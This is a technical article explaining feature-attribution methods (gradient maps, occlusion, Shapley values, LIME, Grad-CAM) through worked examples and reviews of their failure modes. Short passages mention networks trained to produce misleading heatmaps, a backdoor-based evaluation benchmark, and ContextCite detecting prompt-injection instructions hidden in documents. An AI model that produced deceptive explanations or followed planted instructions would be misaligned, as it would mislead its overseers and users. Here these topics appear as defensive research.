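# Additive feature attribution and highlight maps: LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

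## Two ways of saying which inputs mattered

Feature attribution techniques explain single predictions of a trained machine-learning model. Each technique produces an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction. The parts may be pixels in a photograph, words in a review or columns in a patient's record. Researchers have proposed dozens of these techniques, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts them by the mathematical choices behind them. The best known include LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

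Attribution methods produce two kinds of results. Some methods give each part of the input a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to the prediction. Others produce a highlight map, a heatmap that ranks regions by importance but doesn't show negative evidence or add up to a meaningful total. Both often appear on screen as a coloured overlay on the input, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

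### Gradients, occlusion and the baseline

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. If a network gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" a logit of 2, and there are no other classes, the probability of "cat" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. Anyone who wants to know why the network chose "cat" must first pick a number to explain. Most methods use the logit of the winning class.

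An early method for image networks starts from the linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network and displayed their magnitudes as a picture, called a gradient map. For colour images they kept the largest magnitude among the three channels. They discarded the sign because they did not need it to rank pixels and find objects. Their maps located objects with a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, although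 they had not trained their network on object positions.

A derivative measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributed. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, nearly to its upper limit of 1. At x = 1, however, the slope is only about 0.034, so a gradient map would show x as almost irrelevant even though it is the only input and produced the whole output.

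Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives a variant called gradient times input. Each product has a sign, and for a linear model the products add up exactly to the score minus the model's constant, but for other models they generally do not. The multiplication also does not correct the flattening. In the example just given, the input is 1, so the product is still 0.034.

Occlusion does without derivatives. One removes a part of the input, runs the model again and records the change in the output:

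occlusion score of a part = f(whole input) − f(input without the part)

Sarpong and Commey trace the technique for image networks to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across the image and recorded the network's output at each position. The technique works on any model one can run.

But a network that expects a full grid of pixels cannot process an image with missing pixels, so something has to fill the gap. The replacement values come from a baseline, an input that stands for absence. For images, people use a black or grey picture, a blurred copy or the average of the training set. For text, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the example of an empty string. The choice of baseline can decide the result. With a black baseline, "removing" a black pixel changes nothing, so the pixel gets no credit even if the network used it to recognise a black cat. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels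 and colleagues on a method that compares an input with a baseline. According to that work, switching from an all-zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most scores for the same model and input.

### Shapley values

Occlusion can also miss parts that matter, because it removes each part only from the otherwise complete input. If the network can recognise a bicycle in a photograph from either wheel alone, removing one wheel changes its output little, so both wheels score near zero.

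The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. It comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Begin with the baseline, add the parts of the input one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes at each step. Then do the same for every other possible order. A part's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all of them. As a formula, with d parts in total,

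φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when the parts in S are present and the baseline supplies the rest. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

These values sum to f(input) − f(baseline). Within any single order, the steps lead from the baseline to the full input, so the changes along the way must add up to that difference, and so must their average over all orders. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^d combinations of the d parts, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above about 20 parts, so practical software estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under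 the name SHAP and proved that no other additive scores have a certain set of desirable properties.

Attributions still depend on the baseline after averaging over orders. For example, the model f = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input changes, and it gets the full 1. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a reader needs to know which baseline was used to interpret them.

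### Additive form, efficiency and sign

People often run together three properties of an attribution that can come apart.

An additive explanation is a constant plus one number for each input part that is present. Lundberg and Lee used this form to define a class of methods. The definition covers only the form of the explanation, so the numbers may fit the model well or badly.

Efficiency means that the scores sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. It is also called completeness, local accuracy or summation-to-delta, and in the LRP literature, conservation. It is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it is easy to satisfy without improving the explanation. Any heatmap with a positive total, even a random one, can be rescaled so that its values sum to the logit.

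A signed contribution is a score whose sign shows whether a part of the input raised or lowered the output. Occlusion gives signed scores but does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that the scores sum to the difference between the output and a baseline. Taking the absolute values of Shapley values removes their signs, and the results usually no longer sum to that difference.

LIME's attributions are additive and signed, but LIME fits them approximately, so their sum need not match the prediction, as Lundberg and Lee point out. LRP passes the output score back through the network under a rule that keeps the total the same at every layer, so the values it assigns to the inputs add up to that score. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which discards the negative evidence. The usual display, described in the chapter *Saliency Maps* of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning,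 then rescales the remaining values to run from 0 to 1, which discards the total.

### "Good", "not" and "not good"

A model small enough to work through by hand shows what the three properties do and don't deliver. Suppose a program scores film reviews, with positive numbers for praise, and looks at only two words. Let g be 1 if the review contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and let n do the same for "not". The score is

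f = 2g − n − 4 ReLU(g + n − 1)

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With neither word the score is 0. "Good" alone gives 2 and "not" alone gives −1. With both words the ReLU switches on and the score is 2 − 1 − 4 = −3, as befits a film that is "not good".

The task is to explain the score of −3 relative to the empty review. The two words can be added in either order. Adding "good" first raises the score from 0 to 2, and adding it after "not" lowers the score from −1 to −3, so its average effect is 0. Adding "not" lowers the score by 1 when it comes first and by 5 when it comes second, so its average effect is −3. Occlusion deletes each word in turn from the full review, which leaves a score of −1 without "good" and 2 without "not". With both words present, the derivatives are −2 for g and −5 for n.

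| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Occlusion | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Gradient map (magnitudes) | 2 | 5 | no meaning |

The Shapley values satisfy efficiency, but the sum of the occlusion values is off by 4. Rewriting the model shows why. When g and n are each 0 or 1, the ReLU term equals the product gn, so the score is f = 2g − n − 4gn. The last term is an interaction, which appears only when both words do. Occlusion assigns the full −4 to each word and so counts it twice. The Shapley value splits it equally, so "good" gets its own +2 and half of −4, which makes zero.

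So "good" receives an attribution of zero, even though adding it changes the score by two points whether or not the review already contains "not". The arithmetic is correct, but the zero doesn't mean that the model ignored the word. Deleting "good" from this review would raise its score from −3 to −1. The Shapley explanation (zero for "good", −3 for "not") also gives wrong scores when used as a small model itself. It predicts 0 for a review with only "good", where the real score is 2, and −3 for one with only "not", where the real score is −1.

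Different scores for the two words would not fix this. An additive explanation that is right about the empty review and about each word alone has to give the pair 2 − 1 = 1, but the model gives −3. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) makes the same point about importance across a whole dataset, where an additive summary is often imperfect because a feature's contribution generally depends on which other features are already present. One solution is to add terms for pairs, as in the extended additive models that Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) describe in *Interpretability and Explainability*. Here that would mean reporting +2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −4 for the combination, which reproduces the model exactly. This adds only one term for two words, but 1,225 terms for an image cut into 50 patches.

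A highlight map made from the magnitudes in the last row would mark both words, with "not" brighter. In this respect it is more useful than the Shapley values, because it shows that "good" mattered. It doesn't show that the two words together turned praise into criticism, or even that the score went down. A map that keeps only positive values would leave both words dark, since both occlusion scores are negative. To highlight them, one would have to explain −f, the evidence that the review is hostile.

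### The sign depends on the output

That reversal was harmless because f and −f are plainly opposites. A less obvious reversal can occur between a class's logit and its probability. Suppose a network gives classes A and B equal logits and a probability of 0.50 each. A new feature then adds 1 to the logit of A and 2 to the logit of B. An explanation of A's logit correctly gives the feature a contribution of +1. But A's probability has fallen to e/(e + e²), or about 0.27, so an explanation of that probability also correctly gives the feature a contribution of −0.23.

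*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers written as equations, derives the general rule for small changes. A feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds its average effect on all the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. At the tie, the feature's effect on A is 1 and the weighted average is 1.5, so the feature does not raise the probability of A.

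Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend on the differences between logits. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows how this affects heatmaps of the Grad-CAM family, which combine a network's feature maps (the grids of activations that the channels of a convolutional layer produce) into one picture. In a network with a simple final layer, changing the weight of a single feature map by the same amount for every class doesn't affect the probabilities, but it brightens or fades the heatmap wherever that feature map is active. A large enough change turns positive evidence into negative. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) treats this as a security problem, since someone could train a network to produce misleading maps without making its decisions worse.

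The natural fix is to explain the difference between two logits. In the tied example, the feature contributes 1 − 2 = −1 to the margin of A over B, which agrees with the fall in probability. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes these margins to concepts inside a network, so the sign shows which of two classes a concept favours. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, subtract one class's heatmap from another's, which cancels anything added equally to both.

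There is still a case for the plain logit. Simonyan and colleagues preferred it when they generated images to fit a class, because they wanted to isolate that class, and a probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Probabilities also flatten out, like the curve above. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports an image that a network classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The gradient of the probability was nearly zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed from it did not highlight the animal, while the map from the logit did. The probability worked better on a picture with a boxer dog and a tiger cat. When the target class was the cat, the map from the logit highlighted the dog, while the map from the probability highlighted the cat.

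Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study by Wang and Wang on older image networks and measured how much it matters whether an explanation uses the logit or the probability. Nudging pixels in the direction of the logit's gradient raised the logit, while nudging them along a weighted contrast with the other classes, which amounts to following the probability's gradient, raised the probability and the accuracy. They then applied Grad-CAM, without its usual removal of negative values, to a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. They blurred everything except the regions scored as positive for the runner-up species and measured that species' share of the top two species' combined probability. The share rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when the regions were chosen from the logit, and to 0.76 when they were chosen from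 the probability.

That gap is large, but the choice of images made a large gap more likely. The test used only images where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1, so there was always a plausible second class to contrast with the first. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. The two findings are compatible if the difference depends on how many classes are plausible for a given image, which can be two even in a network with 200 classes.

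## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

No additive explanation can reproduce a model whose inputs interact, as the review scorer with "good" and "not" showed. LIME searches for the closest one. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the complex model near that input, and its coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed LIME to work on any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016), so it uses only the model's outputs, not its internals.

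### The algorithm

LIME begins by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise, which may differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may compute with long lists of numbers that stand for words, but LIME describes a text by the words it contains. In an image, the parts are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. A list of 0s and 1s, written z′, records which parts are present. For the original input, every entry is 1.

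Next, LIME draws random samples. For each one, it picks how many parts to keep and then which ones. It deletes the other words, or paints the other superpixels grey, and runs the model on the altered input z to obtain f(z). For a classifier, f is normally the probability of one class, so a LIME explanation usually concerns a probability and not a logit, and each class needs its own explanation.

Samples that resemble the original input x count for more in the fit. Each has the weight

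π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. For images D is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and for text it is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. A sample at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.

The explanation is the linear model g(z′) = w · z′ that minimises

sum over samples of π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

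The sum measures how badly g approximates the model near x. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, so K limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best K parts exactly would mean comparing every possible choice, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 superpixels out of 60.

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid that search with a shortcut they call K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which forces many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso selects K parts by following the lasso's solutions as the penalty changes. It then refits their weights by least squares without the penalty, because the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

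In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have exposed. It gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

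### Where the image code differs from the paper

The released software does not follow the paper exactly. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default settings of the image version.

| Step | 2016 paper | Image code, as described in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an absent superpixel | Grey | The superpixel's own mean colour |
| Choosing which parts to keep | A random number of parts, then random parts | A fair coin toss for each superpixel |
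| Distance D | Euclidean | Cosine, between the lists of 0s and 1s |
| Weight | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2ν²), with ν = 0.25 |
| Fit | K-Lasso | Ridge regression |

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them slightly but does not set any to zero, so every superpixel gets a score. By default, LIME uses 1,000 samples and divides the image into superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position.

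Garreau and Mardaoui found that quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. With one coin toss for each of 60 superpixels, a typical sample lacks about 30, and fewer than one sample in ten thousand lacks fewer than 15. The surrogate therefore describes how the model responds to half-erased pictures rather than to small changes in the original. The weights do little to correct this, since a sample that lacks half its superpixels has a weight of 0.50, and one that lacks 60% still has a weight of 0.34. The text version first draws the number of words to delete at random, so some of its samples are nearly complete texts.

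### Kernel width in the two-word example

The review scorer has only four possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. The scores are 0 for the empty review, 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −3 for both together. LIME fits the surrogate, which has an intercept and one coefficient per word, without a penalty.

If all four inputs have equal weight, the best fit has an intercept of 1 and coefficients of 0 for "good" and −3 for "not". It scores the full review at 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, while the model scores it at −3. This surrogate is off by 1 on all four inputs.

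Now suppose the full review has weight 1, a review with one word deleted has weight 0.5, and the empty review has weight 0.25. The paper's kernel gives these weights if D² is the number of deleted words and σ is about 1.2. The coefficients become −0.67 and −3.67. As the weight on the empty review goes to zero, they approach −2 and −5.

| Weight with one word deleted | Weight with both deleted | Intercept | "good" | "not" | Surrogate's score for the full review |
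|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.78 | −0.67 | −3.67 | −2.56 |
| near 0 | near 0 | 4 | −2 | −5 | −3 |

A formula covers all three rows. If q is the weight with one word deleted and q² the weight with both deleted, the coefficients are

"good": 2 − 4/(1 + q)

"not": −1 − 4/(1 + q)

LIME gives each word its own effect, +2 or −1, plus a share of the −4 interaction. With a very wide kernel (q = 1), each word gets half of the interaction, and the results equal the Shapley values. With a very narrow kernel, each word gets all of it, and the results equal the occlusion scores. Changing only the kernel width can therefore change the explanation of the same prediction. With three or more parts, equal weights do not generally give Shapley values, though Lundberg and Lee found a different kernel that does.

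The surrogate in the last row matches the model's score exactly on the full review, but its score for an empty review, the intercept, is 4, while the model's is 0.

The same thing happens with real text. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) varied the kernel width for one document and tracked the coefficient of the word "came". It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width.

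### Signed coefficients, positive pictures

A part gets a negative coefficient if the class probability tends to be higher when that part is absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient with suspected flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" count for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it.

For images, however, the same paper suggests showing only the superpixels with positive weights, because they suggest why the model might predict the class. Its illustrations grey out the rest of the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui say that users of the software similarly tend to highlight the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. The software can also mark negative superpixels in another colour, but a picture showing only the positive ones is in practice a highlight map, even though the underlying weights are signed.

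All the coefficients and the intercept add up to the surrogate's score for the original input, which may differ from the model's score. In the middle row of the table, the coefficients sum to −4.33, while the model's score for the full review minus its score for the empty one is −3.

### What the coefficients estimate

Garreau and his co-authors worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. For images, the result is simplest when the kernel is very wide:

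coefficient of a superpixel = average of f with the superpixel present − average of f with it absent

Both averages are over random combinations of the other superpixels. For any kernel width, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty.

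Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formula on a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel correctly gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide and absent superpixels are black. This is because each one affects the output only when the other p−1 are all present, which coin tosses seldom produce. With four superpixels, each gets 1/8 and the total is ½, although the detector's output is 1. Shapley values would give each ¼.

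For a linear model, the coefficient of a superpixel is the sum over its pixels of

model's weight for the pixel × (pixel value − replacement value)

This is sensible if the replacement is black, but the default replacement is the superpixel's mean colour. If a model responds to a superpixel's overall brightness, with equal weight on every pixel, the differences from the mean cancel and the coefficient is exactly zero, even if the output depends only on that brightness. With default settings, LIME can therefore miss a model's use of a superpixel's average colour, though it can detect the use of texture or detail inside the superpixel.

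The same formula connects LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui added up integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the five highest superpixels with LIME's top five. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either list. The two methods agreed closely for a simple network with one hidden layer on small images, where the overlap was 0.99, but much less for InceptionV3, a large network, on photographs, where it was 0.35. Chance would give about 0.05.

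#### Columns of numbers

LIME needs an extra step for tables, because a value such as a patient's blood pressure cannot be switched off. It divides each column into bins, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then draws new values from all the bins and records only whether each value falls into the same bin as the original. The coefficient for blood pressure therefore compares values in the patient's bin with values outside it.

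Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified version of this procedure for linear models. They found that the coefficients are proportional to the model's own weights, but that the kernel width can reduce an important column's coefficient to zero. In their formula, the kernel concentrates the samples around a point between the patient's value and the column's average. If that point is in the middle of the patient's bin, the average value inside the bin equals the average outside it, so the coefficient is zero however strongly the model depends on the column.

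For example, suppose a column follows the standard normal distribution and a patient's value is 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The coefficient is zero at a kernel width of about 0.88. With a narrower kernel it becomes negative, even for a model whose output rises steadily with the column.

In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) study the default LIME software. They prove that LIME ignores columns the model does not use and, when the model is linear, gives coefficients proportional to its weights. For models that divide the data into boxes, such as decision trees, they find artefacts that can mislead.

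### Superpixels and half-erased pictures

The detector example also shows how much the coefficients depend on the segmentation, even when the model and image stay the same. If the segmentation puts a sliver of the shape in a neighbouring superpixel, the coefficient of the main superpixel falls from 1 to about ½, and the neighbour also gets about ½.

Automatic segmentation groups pixels by colour and position, not meaning. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists cases where this segmentation fails, such as noisy images, objects that partly hide one another, zebra stripes and many medical images. Noise can also produce superpixels of very different sizes, which changes the areas that LIME marks as relevant. The paper proposes letting users draw the regions. This helps a doctor who wants a score for a particular lesion, but LIME only scores the regions it is given, so a cue that crosses a hand-drawn boundary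 is still hard to see.

Other segmentation algorithms may help too. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several on biological images, including some of tobacco plants, and judged all the alternatives more suitable than quickshift, mainly because they selected fewer irrelevant areas. This is evidence that the explanations looked better to people, but the network may still have used areas that look irrelevant to a biologist.

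Superpixels cannot explain some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no single superpixel accounts for the label.

The pictures LIME shows to the model are also unlike anything in its training data. A network trained on photographs must assign a probability to one with 30 flat patches, and the patches themselves may affect that probability. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove parts, which output they study and how they summarise the results. These choices are separable, so one can change how LIME removes superpixels and keep the regression. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) does this in a variant called LIME-G, which fills the gaps with content from an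 image generator. The samples look more natural, but if the generator paints a missing wheel back onto a bicycle, the wheel would seem unimportant.

### Variation between runs

Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same input and counted how often each feature was among the top three. They did this for several models, and the results varied widely. For one post given to a newsgroup text classifier, the same three words ("crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom") came up every time, and all were relevant to the topic. For another post, the selected words were uninformative, although the classifier's test accuracy was 92%.

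Their most revealing test used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree sorted the cases into six groups by the first three features, and within each group three features decided the label. Zhang and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on these data. For several groups, LIME mostly selected the sorting features and missed the ones that decided the label. When they reduced the spread of LIME's samples to a tenth in one of these groups, LIME found the right features.

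More samples would have reduced random variation but would not have solved this problem. LIME was sampling so widely that it crossed from group to group, and at that distance the sorting features do matter most. With each of the two settings, LIME describes a different aspect of the same prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, over 50 runs on each of two defendants. The researchers considered the explanations trustworthy because of this consistency, but consistency is weak support, since a method with a systematic error returns the same wrong answer every time.

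Theoretical results are of little help in choosing the sample size. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients stabilize once the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows with d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. With 60 superpixels and the default width, that product is over 10⁴⁰. The bound covers the worst case, however. In their experiments with simple models, five runs of 1,000 samples each gave results close to the predicted values.

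Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used several pretrained image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They trained the final layers of each network ten times and produced maps with LIME, Grad-CAM and pixel masking. Among the networks that predicted authenticity well without simply tracking image quality, the maps were usually stable across the ten versions of one network. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. The explanation methods may not be at fault, since two networks can reach the same rating from different cues. Still, a map from one network is weak evidence of what another network, or a person, relies on.

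### Checking the fit and paying for it

Unlike many other attribution methods, LIME has a built-in test, which is to compare the surrogate's prediction for each sample with the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users how well the two agree, because a linear surrogate may fit poorly if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input.

The usual measure of fit is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the "not good" example, this share is 69% with equal weights. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it is 80% if the share is also calculated with those weights, and it approaches 100% as the kernel narrows. The share rises because the input where the surrogate is wrong receives less and less weight. A high score therefore shows that the surrogate fits the heavily weighted samples, and a user also needs to know which samples those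 are.

A low score does not always mean that the model is complicated. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, in their version of tabular LIME, the surrogate's error at the input itself generally stays above zero even for a linear model. This is because the surrogate uses only the bin each value falls in, so it cannot reproduce a slope within a bin.

LIME requires a lot of computation, mainly because it runs the model many times to explain each prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. Faster hardware has shortened these times, but the number of queries has not changed. The default image code still needed 1,000 queries in 2021, whereas integrated gradients needed 20 gradient calculations in Garreau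 and Mardaoui's comparison.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

The same approach can show which passage led a language model to make a particular statement when it answers questions from supplied documents. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence of the documents as a part and delete random sets of sentences. After each deletion they calculate the probability p that the model would produce the original statement. They convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model can predict any number while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A lasso regression then gives each sentence a score.

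Each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted. All samples have the same weight, so there is no kernel width to choose, and the surrogate is not meant to be local.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 queries for each answer. Even 32 can be enough for a long text, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. According to the theory they cite, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences and the surrogate needed 32 queries. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and deleting both changed the log-odds by nearly the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone.

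They checked the fit on question-answering and summarisation tasks. In one test, they deleted the one, three or five sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the statement became. In the other, they deleted random sets of sentences and compared the rankings of the predicted and actual effects. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, and more queries could improve it. The models were all small (Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B), but ContextCite also did better in a more limited test on Llama-3-70B. Predictions were less accurate when the parts were single words, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

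The method can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. It ranked the hidden text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B. In much smaller tests on Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of attacks found by automatic search. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attack, so the attribution was right.

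The queries take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, but they can run in parallel, and the same set serves every statement in the answer. Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In a text where John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

The scores show what the model used, which is different from what supports the statement. If the model learned a fact in training, the sentence that confirms it may get a score near zero. A statement can also depend on the documents indirectly. After writing that someone was born in 1990, a model can derive the person's age from that sentence, and an explanation of the age may then identify no source.

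Repeated facts are harder to handle. If five sentences contain the same fact, the answer changes only when all five are missing, which happens in one sample out of 32 on average. Each sentence then gets about a sixteenth of the effect of removing all five, and a run of 32 queries may miss the effect altogether. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the surrogate on a few deletions kept out of the regression. Those few would probably not include one that removes every copy, so a surrogate that had missed the source of the answer could still score well on the test.

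## Grad-CAM: weighting a network's feature maps by gradients

LIME has to run a model many times because it uses only the model's outputs. Grad-CAM needs less computation because it uses the activations an image network computes while producing its output. It takes the feature maps of one layer, weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds the weighted maps to make a heatmap.

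### Feature maps and class activation mapping

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The responses of one filter form a feature map. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while filters in late layers can respond to parts of objects, such as ears or wheels. The maps usually shrink with depth, but they keep the layout of the image, so the top left corner of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the image.

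Zhou and colleagues used this layout in class activation mapping (CAM), which works on networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map over all its positions. This step has the name global average pooling. A single linear layer then turns the averages into class scores. If Aₖ(i) is the activation of map k at position i, and wₖ is the weight of map k for the class, then

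score = sum over k of wₖ × [ average over i of Aₖ(i) ]

plus a constant, if the last layer has one. Averaging last instead of first gives the same number:

score = average over i of [ sum over k of wₖ Aₖ(i) ]

The bracketed sum in the second line is the CAM value at position i. It can be positive or negative, and its average over the image is the class score.

A network with different final layers must be rebuilt and retrained before CAM can explain it. For VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, this raised the error rate on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%.

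### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients in place of the learned weights. One runs the image through the network, picks a class and takes its logit y. A backward pass from y to the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, gives the derivative of y with respect to every activation there. Averaging these derivatives over the Z positions of each map gives the map's weight:

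αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over i of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

The weight is positive if a small rise across the whole map would raise the logit. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L(i) = ReLU( sum over k of αₖ Aₖ(i) )

This grid is much coarser than the image, so the software enlarges it to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The software then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and colours them for display.

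If the network has the final layers that CAM requires, the derivative is wₖ/Z at every position. The Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is then the CAM map divided by Z, and its sum, rather than its average, equals the score. CAM has no ReLU, but a shorter paper by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), also titled *Grad-CAM*, describes it as rescaling its values to between 0 and 1 for display, like Grad-CAM.

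The calculation takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports a measured time of 0.021 seconds per image for VGG-16 on a single graphics card.

### Two positions and two channels

To see what the last steps remove, suppose a network has two feature maps of two positions each, (4, 0) and (0, 6). The class score is the mean of the first map minus half the mean of the second, which is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

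The derivative of the score with respect to each activation is ½ in the first map and −¼ in the second, so these are the weights. Before the ReLU, the value at the first position is ½ × 4 = 2 and the value at the second is −¼ × 6 = −1.5. These signed values sum to the score. After the ReLU they are 2 and 0, and after rescaling they are 1 and 0.

| First map | Second map | Score | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | On display |
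|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (0, 6) | 0.5 | 2, −1.5 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 7.9) | 0.025 | 2, −1.975 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 10) | −0.5 | 2, −2.5 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
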